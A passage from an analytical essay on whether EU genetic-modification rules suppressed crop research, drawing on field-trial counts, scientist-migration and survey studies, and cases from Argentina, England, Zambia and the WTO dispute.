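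This suppresses research outside Europe, and moving the laboratory would not prevent that. Any comparison between European and American research would also fail to show the effect. Work on insect resistance and herbicide tolerance could continue despite the same halt because American farmers alone would pay enough for those traits.

The evidence for this account is weaker than its logic. We can't tell from a single worldwide decline which of several causes was responsible, and these traits were already becoming rarer in European field trials before the halt. The early successes in flower colour and ripening may also have been the easy ones. To test the explanation properly, we would need to compare traits that depended on European buyers with traits that didn't.

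Graff and colleagues also identified 49 quality innovations that developers expected to bring to market by 2015, 21 of them from 2010 onwards, but cautioned that probably only a fraction would get there. A few years later, European Commission researchers made a similar list in *International Trade and the Global Pipeline of New GM Crops* (2010). Of the 91 new GM crops they expected between 2009 and 2015, only 18 had quality traits. That is about a fifth, roughly the same share as in American field trials from 2002 to 2007, so quality traits were a minority well before the final stage of approval. But neither list includes projects that companies had already abandoned or never began.

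### Did gene scientists move?

If strict rules drive research abroad, some scientists should move too. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024), in *Innovation and Interdependence*, tested this by studying the careers of more than 100,000 gene researchers. They argue that a breakthrough such as CRISPR raises the rewards of working with a technology, which gives scientists more reason to leave countries that restrict it. They expect this to happen only where national rules differ and people are free to move.

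The researchers collected about 120,000 papers on genetic engineering from 2002 to 2021 and used the authors' addresses to identify where each person worked. If a scientist published from Japan and later from Britain, that counted as a move. The study included only people who had published before CRISPR arrived in 2012, so that newcomers to the field would not affect the result. Of the 262,377 employment records, 27 percent were moves across a border. That share is high, and some apparent moves may be two people who share a name, or one person with posts in two countries. The researchers removed the most common names, but this would not catch every case.

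The measure of regulation combines three earlier surveys of national rules into one score for each of 39 countries, from −2.1 for the most permissive to 3.3 for the strictest. The surveys cover human embryo research, gene therapy and changes to human DNA that children would inherit, but not crops. A country with strict rules on embryo research and permissive rules on genetically modified maize would therefore be scored as strict.

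O'Brien-Udry and Pratt then counted the moves between each pair of countries in each year and found that stricter destinations became slightly less popular after 2012. With controls for wealth, research spending and universities, each extra point of strictness reduced moves between a pair of countries by about 0.03 researchers a year. For Germany, which has strict rules, this adds up to a loss of about 31 gene researchers from 2012 to 2019, or four a year. For comparison, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt counted 737 people who stayed in Britain and published in 2005 alone.

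Scientists might have moved to the United States or China for other reasons, such as better funding. To check, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt repeated the analysis with researchers who study mental health and eating disorders, whom gene-editing rules shouldn't affect, and found no significant change among them after 2012. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates with controls were −0.034 for gene researchers and −0.006 for the comparison group, with margins of error so wide that the difference could easily be chance.

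They also found no clear evidence that scientists in strict countries wrote more papers with foreign partners to get around the rules. Strict countries had somewhat fewer gene therapy trials after 2012, and many fewer gene-editing patents. The patent result is hard to interpret because the United States and China both count as permissive and file most of the world's CRISPR patents. The surge in Chinese patents, most of which are filed only in China, would make permissive rules appear to increase patenting even if investment caused the surge.

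It's hard to know how far these results apply to plant science. Some of the rules in the score forbid laboratory experiments, so a scientist who wants to do them has to go abroad. European crop law permits laboratory experiments and becomes strict only when the plants are grown outdoors, which gives plant scientists less reason to leave. But most of the gene researchers in the sample probably never worked with embryos, and including people the rules didn't affect would make the average effect smaller.

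South Korea shows what can happen when the rules do restrict laboratory research. The country banned human cloning in 2002 and restricted embryo research further after its most celebrated cloning scientist, Woo Suk Hwang, was found to have faked results and pressed junior colleagues to donate eggs. Before the scandal, Hwang had told the *New York Times* that his team would move if the government prohibited its work. Other Korean scientists later cloned human embryos in Los Angeles with eggs from American donors, and another group worked on repairing embryo genes in Oregon. In these cases, both the scientists and the restricted work moved to a more permissive place.

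### Public backlash across borders

Research that moves abroad may still cause problems at home. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt argue that the public judges a new technology as a whole, so a scandal in one country can reduce support for it in others. A scandal under one country's lax rules could then reduce support even in countries with strict rules.

They tested this in July 2020 with an online survey of 1,200 Americans, of whom 1,075 passed the attention checks. Everyone read a short introduction to gene editing. One group went straight to the questions, while the others first read a made-up news story about scientists who had altered the genes of babies. The story was set in the United States, Britain or China, depending on the group. Everyone then rated four statements about American gene editing from 0 to 10.

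The American scandal reduced support for public research funding by about 0.6 points and support for patients' access to gene-editing treatments by about 0.5. The Chinese scandal reduced them by 0.9 and 0.8, and also reduced trust in American scientists. The British scandal clearly reduced support for funding, but its effect on support for access was less certain, and it had no effect on trust. The effects of the foreign scandals did not differ statistically from those of the American one. None of the stories increased support for stricter regulation, perhaps because most people already wanted it.

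The story resembled the real case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in November 2018. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt collected about 50,000 tweets that mentioned CRISPR in the 50 days before and after the announcement. Among English-language tweets with emotional wording, the average share of positive words fell from 61 to 50 percent. Sentiment worsened in every country they could examine separately, but these did not include China.

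If this also applies to crops, good regulation at home can't fully protect European plant breeders from a scandal, because an accident in a lightly regulated country could turn European shoppers against them too. Strict rules would make such an accident more likely if they pushed risky projects to that country. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt suggest that this gives governments a reason to coordinate their rules, and they expect similar problems with other breakthroughs, including AI. But they tested people's immediate reactions to edited babies, and a damaged maize field might not upset people for long.

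## Separating the effect of the law from public rejection

European shoppers, supermarkets and activists turned against GM food in the same years the EU stopped approving it. This is the main objection to blaming the law for the decline in crop research, because a company with no buyers would drop its crop even under lenient rules. To separate the two causes, we need cases where only one was present or only one changed.

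### Shops and trial fields

In the summer of 1996, Zeneca's tomato paste outsold its competitors in Britain, even though it was labelled as made from genetically altered tomatoes. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece, and from 33 to just over 50 percent in Britain. The 1990 directive was in force throughout, so new trial rules can't have caused the rise.

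The British supermarket chain Iceland announced that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand food, and almost every large retailer and food manufacturer in Europe followed. A few chains dominated European food retailing and competed on quality, which made them sensitive to campaigns. Manufacturers could still buy conventional ingredients, so they lost little by refusing GM ones. The refusals spread up the supply chain to farmers, some outside Europe, and then to the seed companies, which cut back development.

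Retailer bans affected some crops more than others. Because meat and milk from animals raised on GM feed need no label, supermarkets had less reason to worry about GM maize for feed than about GM sugar or cooking oil. This may be another reason maize trials recovered after 2002 while trials of sugar beet and oilseed rape did not.

Opponents also destroyed trials. Member states told the European Commission that vandalism had ended many of them, though the Commission gives no number. A developer whose trial is destroyed can lose a season's data as well as the plants, and small companies find it harder to absorb the loss or pay for protection. When vandals find a field through trial records that the law makes public, both the law and public rejection contribute to the loss.

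### One law in different countries

All member states apply the same directive to field trials, so the wording of the law can't explain differences between them. From the time the stricter directive took effect in October 2002 until the end of 2007, Spain received 162 notifications and Britain six. The Commission also calculated site-years, multiplying the number of sites in each notification by the number of years it covered. The table compares these figures with the 1999 survey results that Mohorčich reproduces:

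| Country | Opposed to GM food, 1999 | Notifications, 2002–07 | Site-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 30% | 162 | 3,297 |
| France | 65% | 73 | 1,701 |
| Sweden | 59% | 16 | 621 |
| Netherlands | 25% | 22 | 362 |
| Britain | 51–53% | 6 | 23 |
| Finland | 31% | 2 | 9 |

Spain's lead is partly a result of how it collects notifications. Spanish applicants have to notify every year, yet the average Spanish notification covered 2.4 years, so Spain's total may count some site-years more than once. Even divided by 2.4, that total would be about 60 times Britain's.

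Public hostility to GM food does not reliably predict how many site-years a country had. Britons were much more hostile than Spaniards, which could explain why Britain had fewer site-years than Spain. But the French were more hostile still, and France had 74 times as many as Britain. Finns were about as relaxed as Spaniards, yet Finland had almost none. Crops matter too. Spanish farmers were already growing GM maize, whereas beet and rape, which suit the British climate better, can cross with wild relatives. National authorities also decide on each application, so a hostile government can apply the same directive more strictly.

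The comparison can't reveal an effect the directive had in every country, but it gives some idea of how much testing the directive allowed where conditions were good. If all fifteen older member states had filed as many notifications per person as Spain, they would have filed about 270 a year, roughly the number at the 1997 peak. Correcting for Spain's yearly renewals could reduce that to about 115, still more than the 80 or so these countries filed in 2007. But some companies may have gone to Spain to avoid France or Britain, in which case the other countries could not all have matched its rate.

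### Products that failed after approval

The EU removed the main legal obstacle to BASF's Amflora potato in 2010 by approving it for cultivation, but BASF dropped the crop in its 2012 reorganisation, blaming a lack of acceptance. Because Amflora's starch was for industrial use, supermarket bans should have mattered less than for an ordinary potato.

Amflora's failure shows that approval wasn't enough, but it doesn't show that public rejection alone would have made the crop fail. During the 13-year wait for approval, BASF had costs but no sales. The approval was also legally insecure, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2013, after BASF had given up on the crop.

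American examples are more informative because American law was lenient from the start. Farmers grew Monsanto's NewLeaf potato, and Americans ate it, until restaurant chains and caterers told growers they feared campaigns about GM french fries. Activists also helped to stop a herbicide-tolerant wheat. In 1999 Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz gave up GM ingredients because they feared a backlash. Yet by 2006 almost 90 percent of American soybeans were genetically modified. The law was not much more lenient toward soybeans than toward potatoes, but soybeans went mainly into animal feed and processed food, where few shoppers noticed them.

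Some of this American caution came from exporters' fear of losing European customers. That fear is unlikely to explain an earlier case in China, where farmers began planting virus-resistant tobacco in 1992. China withdrew the crop between 1995 and 1997 because tobacco buyers, especially American cigarette makers, thought smokers would reject it. Buyers can therefore suppress a GM crop without a strict law, and they did so before most of Europe had turned against the technology.

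### Medicines and microbes

The EU's definition of a GMO also covers modified bacteria and viruses used in medicine and industry. According to Mohorčich, the public has consistently supported medical biotechnology more than GM food. If the legal category alone had caused the harm, medical biotechnology should have been harmed as much as agricultural biotechnology.

On the whole, the public did not reject genetic modification in medicine. Modified bacteria and yeast now make most of the world's insulin, and no boycott like the one in supermarkets stopped them. But insulin makers keep their microbes in closed tanks, so they don't need consent to release them, and the finished drug goes through medical approval, where governments haven't deadlocked as they have over GM crops. Because medicine had both a friendlier public and easier rules, its success doesn't show which of the two mattered.

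Gene therapies and live vaccines are a closer match for crops, because the modified organism leaves the laboratory. Their developers generally need consent under the release rules, which Britain kept for such products when it left the EU. The British government's list, *Genetically modified organisms*, includes a 2025 application by government scientists to release two modified viruses for veterinary research. Such applications show that some developers put up with the procedure, but not how many gave up. Rejection of GM food does not explain why the EU's share of CRISPR patents was even lower in medicine than in agriculture.

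### Argentina after 2015

Argentina offers a better test because its farmers accepted GM crops long ago. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, says they grow about 25 million hectares of them, including all of the country's soybeans (Yankelevich, 2025). In 2015 Argentina became the first country with specific rules for deciding whether a gene-edited plant counts as a GMO. If the plant contains no stable insertion of a gene construct, regulators treat it as conventional. Developers now receive an answer within 80 working days and can ask while the plant is still at the design stage.

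*Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (Whelan, Gutti and Lema, 2020) compared the developers of these exempt products with those of approved GMOs. For the first two decades, every GMO Argentina approved came from a multinational company, and one company accounted for 40 percent of all approved GM crops. Small local companies and public research institutes developed about half of the exempt products, and small foreign companies developed most of the others. The exempt products also covered a wider range of organisms and traits.

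Goberna, Whelan and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic Editing*, counted 35 gene-editing cases submitted in Argentina between 2015 and 2021. Local developers submitted 66 percent of them, compared with 5 percent of GMOs. About a dozen of the gene-edited products came from abroad, mostly from North America and only a few from Europe. European breeders therefore didn't bring much of their gene editing to Argentina, even after the Court of Justice ruled against them in 2018.

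The lighter rules probably brought in new developers, but other things changed at the same time. Gene editing is cheaper than transgenesis, so small companies would have found it easier to enter under almost any rules. The Argentine government also deliberately supported local research from 2020 to 2023, according to Lewi, Godoy and Simeone (2025) in *Experiences, learnings and perspectives in the regulation of agricultural biotechnology*. For example, it introduced a special rule for moving modified plants from a laboratory to a nearby greenhouse, because the usual permit took about six months. Lema (2023) wrote on a conference slide that most of these developers had started "after/because" of local or regional regulation, which leaves open whether the rules caused their growth or only preceded it. Several of the people who studied the Argentine cases also worked for the regulator, so they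 were in effect assessing their own policy.

A ruling that a plant is exempt also doesn't mean that anyone grows it. In 60 percent of Goberna and colleagues' 35 cases, the product did not yet exist. In *New Genetic engineering Techniques (NGT)*, a report for the Swiss government, Gelinsky (2026) found only three gene-edited crops in cultivation worldwide. These were two types of maize in the United States and a tomato in Japan. American farmers had begun growing an edited oilseed rape in 2015, but it was no longer in cultivation. BioHeuris, an Argentine company, expected to have herbicide-resistant rice and sorghum on the market in 2026 or 2027. Lenient rules don't solve the problems that Gelinsky describes among start-ups, which often can't find a seed company as a partner, run out of money, or discover that a trait that worked in the greenhouse doesn't work in the field.

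Argentina isn't fully independent of foreign opinion and law either. Its regulators check whether a new GM crop is approved in the main export markets, and if it isn't, they may make their own approval conditional on approval there. According to Lema's slides, European and Chinese policies also influenced which products local developers chose.

Canada offers some evidence of how rules affect research when the public doesn't object to the technology. Canadian regulators assess any plant with a sufficiently new trait, even if breeders produced it by conventional methods. Conventionally produced plants make up 39 of Canada's approvals, or 24 percent. Luque and Hubert (2026), in *Evolution of the Canadian regulatory system for plant biotechnology*, report that breeders often couldn't tell which traits would count as new, and that some public breeding programmes shrank or closed for fear of an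 expensive assessment. Luque and Hubert work for CropLife Canada, an industry association, and don't say how many programmes were affected. If they are right, unclear rules can suppress research even when activists don't oppose it.

### England after 2022

England changed its rules while the EU's stayed in place. In 2022 the government let developers test gene-edited plants after notifying it, without applying for consent, if the plants' genetic changes could also have come from nature or traditional breeding. Parliament passed the Precision Breeding Act in 2023, and the detailed regulations took effect on 13 November 2025, according to the government's *Precision breeding register* (2025). Under draft guidance from ACRE (2025), the committee that advises the government on GMO releases, developers should send a notice at least 20 days before a trial. The EU procedure can take much longer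 and end in a refusal.

The reference numbers on the government's list had reached 14 for 2025. On 8 September 2026, the government published a *Precision breeding release notice* (2026) under the new regulations from Rothamsted Research, a crop science institute, for oilseed rape with larger seeds. It was number 10 for the year. If the numbering is consecutive, England has had notices at a rate of about 14 a year under both versions of the lighter rules.

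Testbiotech counted about 100 gene-edited trials in the EU and Britain up to March 2026. If it counts the 2025 notifications as the government does, at least 14 of those were British, which leaves at most about 86 for the EU in ten years, or fewer than nine a year. England, with roughly an eighth of the EU's population, has therefore recently started more of these trials each year than the EU averaged over the decade.

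The gap in actual testing may be wider or narrower than the gap in these numbers. The government's guidance, *Submitting a release notice for a precision bred plant*, allows one notice to cover several plants of the same species and repeated trials, so England may have more trials than notices. But EU notifications also often cover several years and sites. England also had strong plant science institutes before 2022, and gene editing was spreading everywhere. To measure the law's effect, we would need to know how many such trials England would have had under the old rules, and the six British notifications of 2002–07 are too old to use for that estimate.

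The reform may also have made trials harder for vandals to attack. Testbiotech complains that the British public has hardly any access to information about them, although the government publishes each developer's name, plant and intended trait. If developers came forward because they were less afraid of vandalism, part of the increase comes from weaker opposition rather than less paperwork. Even so, England is the best evidence that lighter rules lead to more field trials. The reform probably mostly allowed work that English scientists already wanted to do, since Rothamsted was already in England. French researchers have taken a few trials to Britain, but nobody has shown that these trials make up much of the total.

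The EU's new rules for gene-edited plants will eventually allow a similar comparison across 27 countries. Officials are still preparing the measures needed to apply the rules, according to the European Commission's *Plants section*.

### How law and opinion affect each other

Law and public opinion influenced each other, although these comparisons treat them as separate causes. In the 1990s Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth looked for already sceptical governments, such as Austria's and Denmark's, and helped them obtain scientific papers that supported objections to new crops. By 1998 there were so many requests for further risk information that the approval system stopped working. The French and British governments, which had supported the technology, changed position as protests grew. Public opposition had therefore helped to create the legal obstacle that the moratorium imposed.

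The law also helped opponents. Ely and colleagues argue that the 1990 directive presented GMOs as unknown and risky by putting them in a category of their own, which limited how Europeans could later debate them. They cite research by Phil Macnaghten and Margret Habets, who found that labelling created an unprecedented opportunity for public debate and consumer pressure. The long procedure may have helped opponents too, because every disputed application gave newspapers another reason to write about GM food. George Gaskell, a social psychologist, found that opposition grew with the amount of press coverage, whether or not the coverage was negative.

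Strict rules might also reassure people, and the EU wrote its stricter laws partly to restore the trust regulators had lost over BSE. According to Ichim, Europeans' attitudes to GM food later became more favourable, as we would expect if the laws had reassured them. But shops also stocked very little labelled GM food by then, so people had less to object to.

We can at least say that EU law alone did not determine public opinion. In 1996, 69 percent of Austrians opposed GM food but only 20 percent of Spaniards did, though the same directive applied in both countries.

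### How much of the decline the law explains

The annual number of trial notifications fell by 208 between 1997 and 2002. The EU barely changed its trial rules until the end of that period, so the rules explain very little of the fall. The stop in product approvals explains more. After approvals resumed, the annual number rose by 55 by 2007, about a quarter of the loss. If public opinion changed little in between, that quarter is the part we can most reasonably attribute to the stop in approvals.

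The estimate depends on which countries and companies are included. Without the countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007, the recovery was only about an eighth of the loss. For large companies alone it was nearly half, which makes sense because they had the most to gain from approvals. The law's true share of the loss could be higher, since a company that has closed a research programme may not reopen it when the rules improve. It could also be lower, because some of the recovery may reflect the end of confusion over the new directive, or new traits that companies would have tested anyway.

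A government deciding whether to repeal a rule needs to know what would happen if the law changed and public opinion did not. In Europe around 2000, company trials would probably have partly recovered, mostly in feed maize, while supermarkets continued to keep GM food off their shelves. A historian explaining why the trials disappeared would attribute more of the loss to public opposition, because it contributed to both the moratorium and the retailer bans.

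The evidence that the law was responsible is stronger for the second collapse, after 2010. Public attitudes were becoming more favourable, so growing hostility is an unlikely cause. The trial rules hadn't changed, but deadlocked votes and national bans had left companies with almost no prospect of selling seed in Europe. Those obstacles could explain most of the fall, though there is no suitable comparison country that was outside the EU's approval system in those years.

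## Whether European rules changed laws and trade elsewhere

A company that gives up selling to European farmers can still develop crops for farmers elsewhere, unless other governments adopt similar rules or foreign growers refuse crops that Europeans won't buy. If either happened widely, Europe's precautionary rules would have suppressed research abroad as well as at home and left fewer places for European research to move to.

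### The Cartagena Protocol

Precaution entered international law on GMOs through the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms. Governments adopted it in Montreal in January 2000, and it took effect in 2003. By 2024 it had 173 parties.

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), in the text published by the Centre for International Law, applies its main procedure to organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seed. Before the first shipment, the exporter must notify the importing country, which has 270 days to decide on the basis of a risk assessment. If the country does not respond, that does not count as consent. Under Article 10.6, a lack of scientific certainty about possible harm "shall not prevent" a country from taking a decision to avoid or minimise it.

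The treaty is less strict about grain for food, feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade in GM crops. A government that approves such a crop must tell the other member countries within 15 days, and each importing country then decides under its own law. Organisms that stay in closed laboratories are exempt from the consent procedure. Like EU law, the treaty is therefore strictest about living plants in open fields.

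The negotiators disagreed about where in the treaty precaution should appear. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay, known as the Miami Group, were willing to mention it in the preamble, the objective and an annex, but not in the article on import decisions. At talks in September 1999 they pointed out that putting it there would be the principle's first operational use in an environmental agreement, according to BRIDGES Weekly Trade News Digest (1999). The EU, the central and eastern European countries, most developing countries, and a group that included Japan and Switzerland wanted it in the article. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000) reports that the majority prevailed on the last night, shortly before delegates adopted the treaty.

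The negotiators of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety left its relationship to trade law unresolved. One clause of the preamble states that the Protocol does not change countries' rights and obligations under existing agreements, and the next states that this does not make the Protocol subordinate to them.

The Protocol was only partly an export of European law. Falkner (2006), in *The European Union as a 'Green Normative Power'*, argues that the EU began as a laggard on international biotechnology rules and became a leader only when domestic economic and political interests shifted. In some respects, developing countries wanted a stricter treaty than the EU did. They pressed for it to cover medicines, which the EU was content to leave to other international bodies. They also worried that the proposed lighter procedure for grain would let exporters treat silence as consent, while the EU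 called it useful.

The treaty's effect on farming is hard to measure. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, call the treaty one of the biggest barriers to agricultural biotechnology. In their sample of 55 countries, 19 of the 49 parties had adopted GM crops by 2019, compared with five of the six non-parties. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation, and six is a very small comparison group. Some of the causation probably runs the other way, because the United States, Canada and Argentina, which all stayed out of the treaty, already grew GM crops on a large scale when they opposed its precautionary clauses. Brazil and India, which joined, are among the five largest growers.

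### Did Europe spread caution to Africa?

By 2010, fifteen years after American farmers began planting GM crops, only two governments in sub-Saharan Africa had approved any for commercial planting. South Africa had approved maize, soybeans and cotton, and Burkina Faso had approved cotton. In *GMO foods and crops* (2010), the American political scientist Robert Paarlberg blames European influence. He argues that Europeans could reject the technology with little loss because few of them farmed and their farms were already productive, but that the same caution did far more harm in Africa, where about 60 percent of people were farmers and yields were low.

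He describes several ways European caution could have spread to Africa. African governments received three times as much aid from Europe as from the United States, and European donors encouraged them to write precautionary laws. Africa's farm exports to Europe were six times those to the United States. Campaign groups based in Europe warned African officials about GM food, and many of those officials had studied in Europe and considered its practices the best available.

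The most specific evidence comes from a United Nations programme that helped governments draft biosafety laws. European countries contributed about three times as much as the United States to the fund that paid for it. By October 2006, 23 African governments had completed a framework under the programme, and 21 had chosen what Paarlberg calls the strongest approach, binding rules approved by parliament.

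That figure describes the legal form of the rules but is weak evidence of how strict they were, since a parliament can also pass a permissive law. Paarlberg is more persuasive on how the systems worked in practice. A developer needed a national committee's permission for every field trial and again before releasing seed, and the committee could block a crop by failing to decide. This affects research directly. Scientists at a laboratory in Missouri can't find out how drought-tolerant maize performs in Kenyan fields unless a Kenyan committee allows a trial.

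Ian Scoones and Dominic Glover, who study agriculture in developing countries, criticised Paarlberg's book on the subject in *Nature* in 2009. They wrote that dogmatism for or against GM crops "helps no one, and least of all African farmers", as quoted by the STEPS Centre, a research centre Scoones co-directed. Their complaint about the debate is fair, but it doesn't explain why African governments acted as they did.

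A better reply is that these governments had little to gain from the crops on offer. Center for Global Development's *Can GMOs Deliver* accepts that much of Africa followed the EU's approach. But it also notes that companies designed the early GM crops for large industrial farms. These were mainly soybeans and maize, used mostly for animal feed and biofuel. A government with many small farmers and few seed inspectors could reasonably decide to wait, even without European advice. African delegates' demands during the Protocol negotiations also suggest they had concerns of their own.

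Paarlberg supports his case by noting that Latin American countries, traditionally in the US sphere of influence, mostly followed the American approach, as did the Philippines, a former American colony. But Argentina and Brazil also had large soybean farms that stood to profit from herbicide tolerance, so either foreign influence or economic interest could explain their choice. Peru is in the same supposed sphere of influence, yet it has banned GM cultivation since 2011 and extended the ban to 2035.

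Asian countries copied the European rules more loosely. Japan and South Korea introduced compulsory labels for GM food around 2001, but Japan required them only when GM material exceeded 5 percent of an ingredient and South Korea when it exceeded 3 percent, compared with 0.9 percent in the EU. China approved no new GM food crops in the first years of the European moratorium, according to *Rethinking the Regulation of Bioengineered Crops*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation. Fear of losing exports may have contributed, but Chinese farmers continued to grow GM cotton, and since 2023 the government has licensed GM maize and soybean seed.

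### Zambia and the food aid of 2002

In 2002, drought and failed harvests left millions of people in southern Africa short of food. The United States offered maize, some of it genetically modified. Zambia's government refused it in August and, after sending scientists abroad to investigate, confirmed the refusal in October. President Levy Mwanawasa said that hunger was no reason to feed his people poison.

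European influence on this decision is well documented. According to Paarlberg, Greenpeace told Zambian officials that organic sales to Europe would collapse if they let GMOs in. A British group warned, without evidence, that GM maize might form a virus similar to HIV. An export company and the national farmers' union also wanted to protect sales of organic baby corn to Europe. They were worried because in 2000 European buyers had stopped taking Namibian beef after learning that the cattle ate South African GM maize, even though European law didn't require them to stop.

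Growing GM crops posed little danger to exports from eastern and southern Africa. Paarlberg (2006) calculated that most of the region's exports that buyers might consider genetically modified went to other African countries. South Africa, which grew GM crops, kept increasing its food sales to Europe.

Export fears can't fully explain Zambia's refusal. GM maize could have spread into Zambian fields if farmers had planted some of the donated grain, but milling the grain first would have prevented that. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique accepted the aid on condition that it was milled. Zambia refused even milled maize, so its government must also have been worried about health or public opinion. Zambian officials argued that Americans' experience of eating GM maize had limited relevance to people who ate maize at almost every meal.

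Zambia's neighbours dealt with many of the same donors, buyers and campaigners but made a different choice. In a student thesis, *Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs) and Southern African Food Policy*, Leahey suggests that Zimbabwe had to accept the maize because its land seizures had so badly damaged its farming. European pressure probably made all these governments more cautious, but how far each acted on that caution depended on domestic politics and how urgently it needed food.

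Issues in Science and Technology's *Reinvigorating Genetically Modified Crops* reports that hardship grew before the United Nations replaced most of the rejected shipments with non-GM maize from Tanzania and South Africa. In January 2003, about 6,000 hungry people in one town overpowered an armed police officer and looted a store of American maize that they expected the government to remove.

### The wheat that farmers didn't want

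Foreign buyers can also stop a crop in a country whose own rules are lenient. In late 2002 Monsanto applied for approval in the United States and Canada for a spring wheat that tolerated its weedkiller Roundup. It shelved the wheat in May 2004, before either country had cleared it for planting.

Much of the opposition came from farmers, many of whom already grew GM soybeans or rapeseed. The United States exported about half its wheat, and Canada exported most of its crop. The Canadian Wheat Board, which then sold all of western Canada's export wheat, reported that about four-fifths of its customers wanted non-GM wheat. Robert Wisner, an economist at Iowa State University, estimated in 2003 that the United States could lose 30 to 50 percent of its foreign sales of this type of wheat, and that its price could fall by about a third. A farmers' group that opposed the wheat had commissioned the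 estimate.

Farmers might oppose a crop that would save some of them money because it can raise costs for the rest. Suppose 100 growers each produce 1,000 tonnes of wheat, and half of them adopt a GM variety that saves them $8 a tonne. The other half must then prove to foreign buyers that their wheat is conventional, which costs them $12 a tonne. The adopters gain $400,000 and the others lose $600,000, so the growers as a group are $200,000 worse off, even though each adopter made a sensible choice.

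Europe was only part of the reason Monsanto gave up on GM wheat. Japanese millers, who were major customers, also rejected it. Monsanto pointed out that the area planted with spring wheat in the United States and Canada had shrunk by about a quarter since 1997, which made the project less attractive than its work on other crops. But GM soybeans sold well abroad during the same years, because most of them were fed to animals whose meat was sold unlabelled, whereas GM wheat would have ended up in labelled bread.

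The resistance eventually ended, and by then Brazil was a more important market than Europe, or any other, in Argentina's decision on GM wheat. In 2020 Argentina approved a drought-tolerant variety on condition that Brazil, its largest customer, would accept it. Brazil cleared the flour in 2021, and Argentina allowed sales in 2022.

### What it costs to keep harvests apart

Farmers who sell conventional grain from a region that also grows GM crops need pure seed, a gap between fields and clean machinery. Traders need separate storage and transport, and they test samples along the way. The €40-a-tonne premium on non-GM feed in Europe reflects this work.

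Costs can be much higher when a variety has no European approval at all. EU law allows up to 0.9 percent of an approved GM crop without a label if its presence is accidental or unavoidable, but it has no such allowance for unapproved varieties. In 2006 American officials announced that the commercial harvest contained traces of an experimental herbicide-tolerant rice. Bayer had never sold the rice, but its predecessor had tested it in field trials in the American South several years earlier. The EU required tests on American long-grain rice, and exports to Europe collapsed. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay American rice growers up to $750 million.

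Exporters therefore try to keep new varieties off the market until their main customers approve them. In early 2016 Monsanto began selling an American soybean that tolerated the weedkiller dicamba, although the EU had not yet authorised imports of the bean. Several large grain traders refused the beans until the EU approved them that July. China has similar power. When it rejected American maize in 2013 because of an unapproved Syngenta trait, farmers sued the company, which later settled for about $1.5 billion.

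These cases come close to a Brussels effect, because American farmers changed what they planted or sold to suit European law. But the effect stops once the EU approves a variety for import. Farmers who wait a season for that approval don't have to follow European cultivation rules, and the developer can continue its research in the meantime.

### Do countries with similar rules trade more?

Mauro Vigani, Valentina Raimondi and Alessandro Olper tested the link between GMO rules and trade in a 2012 article in the *World Trade Review*. They scored the rules of about 60 countries on matters such as approval, risk assessment, labelling and traceability, then compared the scores for each pair of countries.

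They used a gravity model, which economists use to predict how much two countries trade from the size of their economies and the distance between them. In simplified form, with a term added for regulation, it is:

log(trade) = a + b × log(size of both economies) − c × log(distance) − d × (difference in GMO rules)

Economists found that countries with different GMO rules traded less with each other than their size and distance apart would predict. Differences in labelling, approval and traceability rules mattered most.

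Countries might also copy the rules of partners they already trade with, in which case trade would cause the similarity in rules. Vigani and his colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and the result held. Such adjustments require a factor that influences a country's rules and affects its trade only through those rules, which is difficult to find. The direction of cause is therefore less certain than the association.

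The finding is more consistent with countries forming regulatory blocs than with all of them converging on European rules. Countries have a reason to match the rules of their main export markets, whether those are in Europe or in more lenient neighbouring countries. The finding is also an average, with large exceptions. Brazil and Argentina have very different rules from the EU, yet they supply much of its soya because the EU authorises their main varieties for import.

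### The trade ruling of 2006

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The events in Zambia had helped persuade American officials that European policy threatened food aid as well as American exports, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

In September 2006, a WTO panel ruled against the EU over its moratorium on the ground of "undue delay", as Ludlow and colleagues correctly report. The panel found that the EU had taken too long over 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. In a separate part of the case, which did concern evidence about risk, it found that six member states had banned products already approved by the EU without basing the bans on a proper risk assessment. People who favour lighter rules often overstate what the panel decided. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, for example, write in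 *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology* that it found no evidence to support the EU's claims about risk.

The panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe, and the complainants had not challenged the EU's right to require approval before sale. The EU had hoped the Cartagena Protocol would help it defend precautionary rules against trade complaints, but the panel declined to apply the treaty because the three complaining countries were not parties to it.

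The ruling changed little. The EU had already resumed approvals in May 2004 with an insect-resistant sweet maize for import. Member states continued to deadlock, and several times voted down the Commission's attempts to make Austria and other countries lift their bans. Canada settled the dispute in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks with the EU. The United States kept the option of trade sanctions but didn't impose any. The 2015 opt-out let governments ban cultivation without claiming a risk.

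### Where the effect stopped

Despite European caution, farmers worldwide planted about 206 million hectares of GM crops in 27 countries in 2023, according to the consultancy AgbioInvestor. That is roughly an eighth of the world's cropland, up from 190 million hectares in 2019.

European resistance is easier to see in which GM crops farmers grow. Lubieniechi and colleagues report that soybeans, maize, cotton and rapeseed took up more than 98 percent of the GM area in 2019. These crops mostly become feed, fibre or oil, and people eat little of them in a recognisable form. But Europe is not the only cause of this narrow range, because approval costs also favour crops with very large markets. Even in Canada, which never had a European-style moratorium, multinational companies developed 89 percent of the plants approved under the country's rules for new traits.

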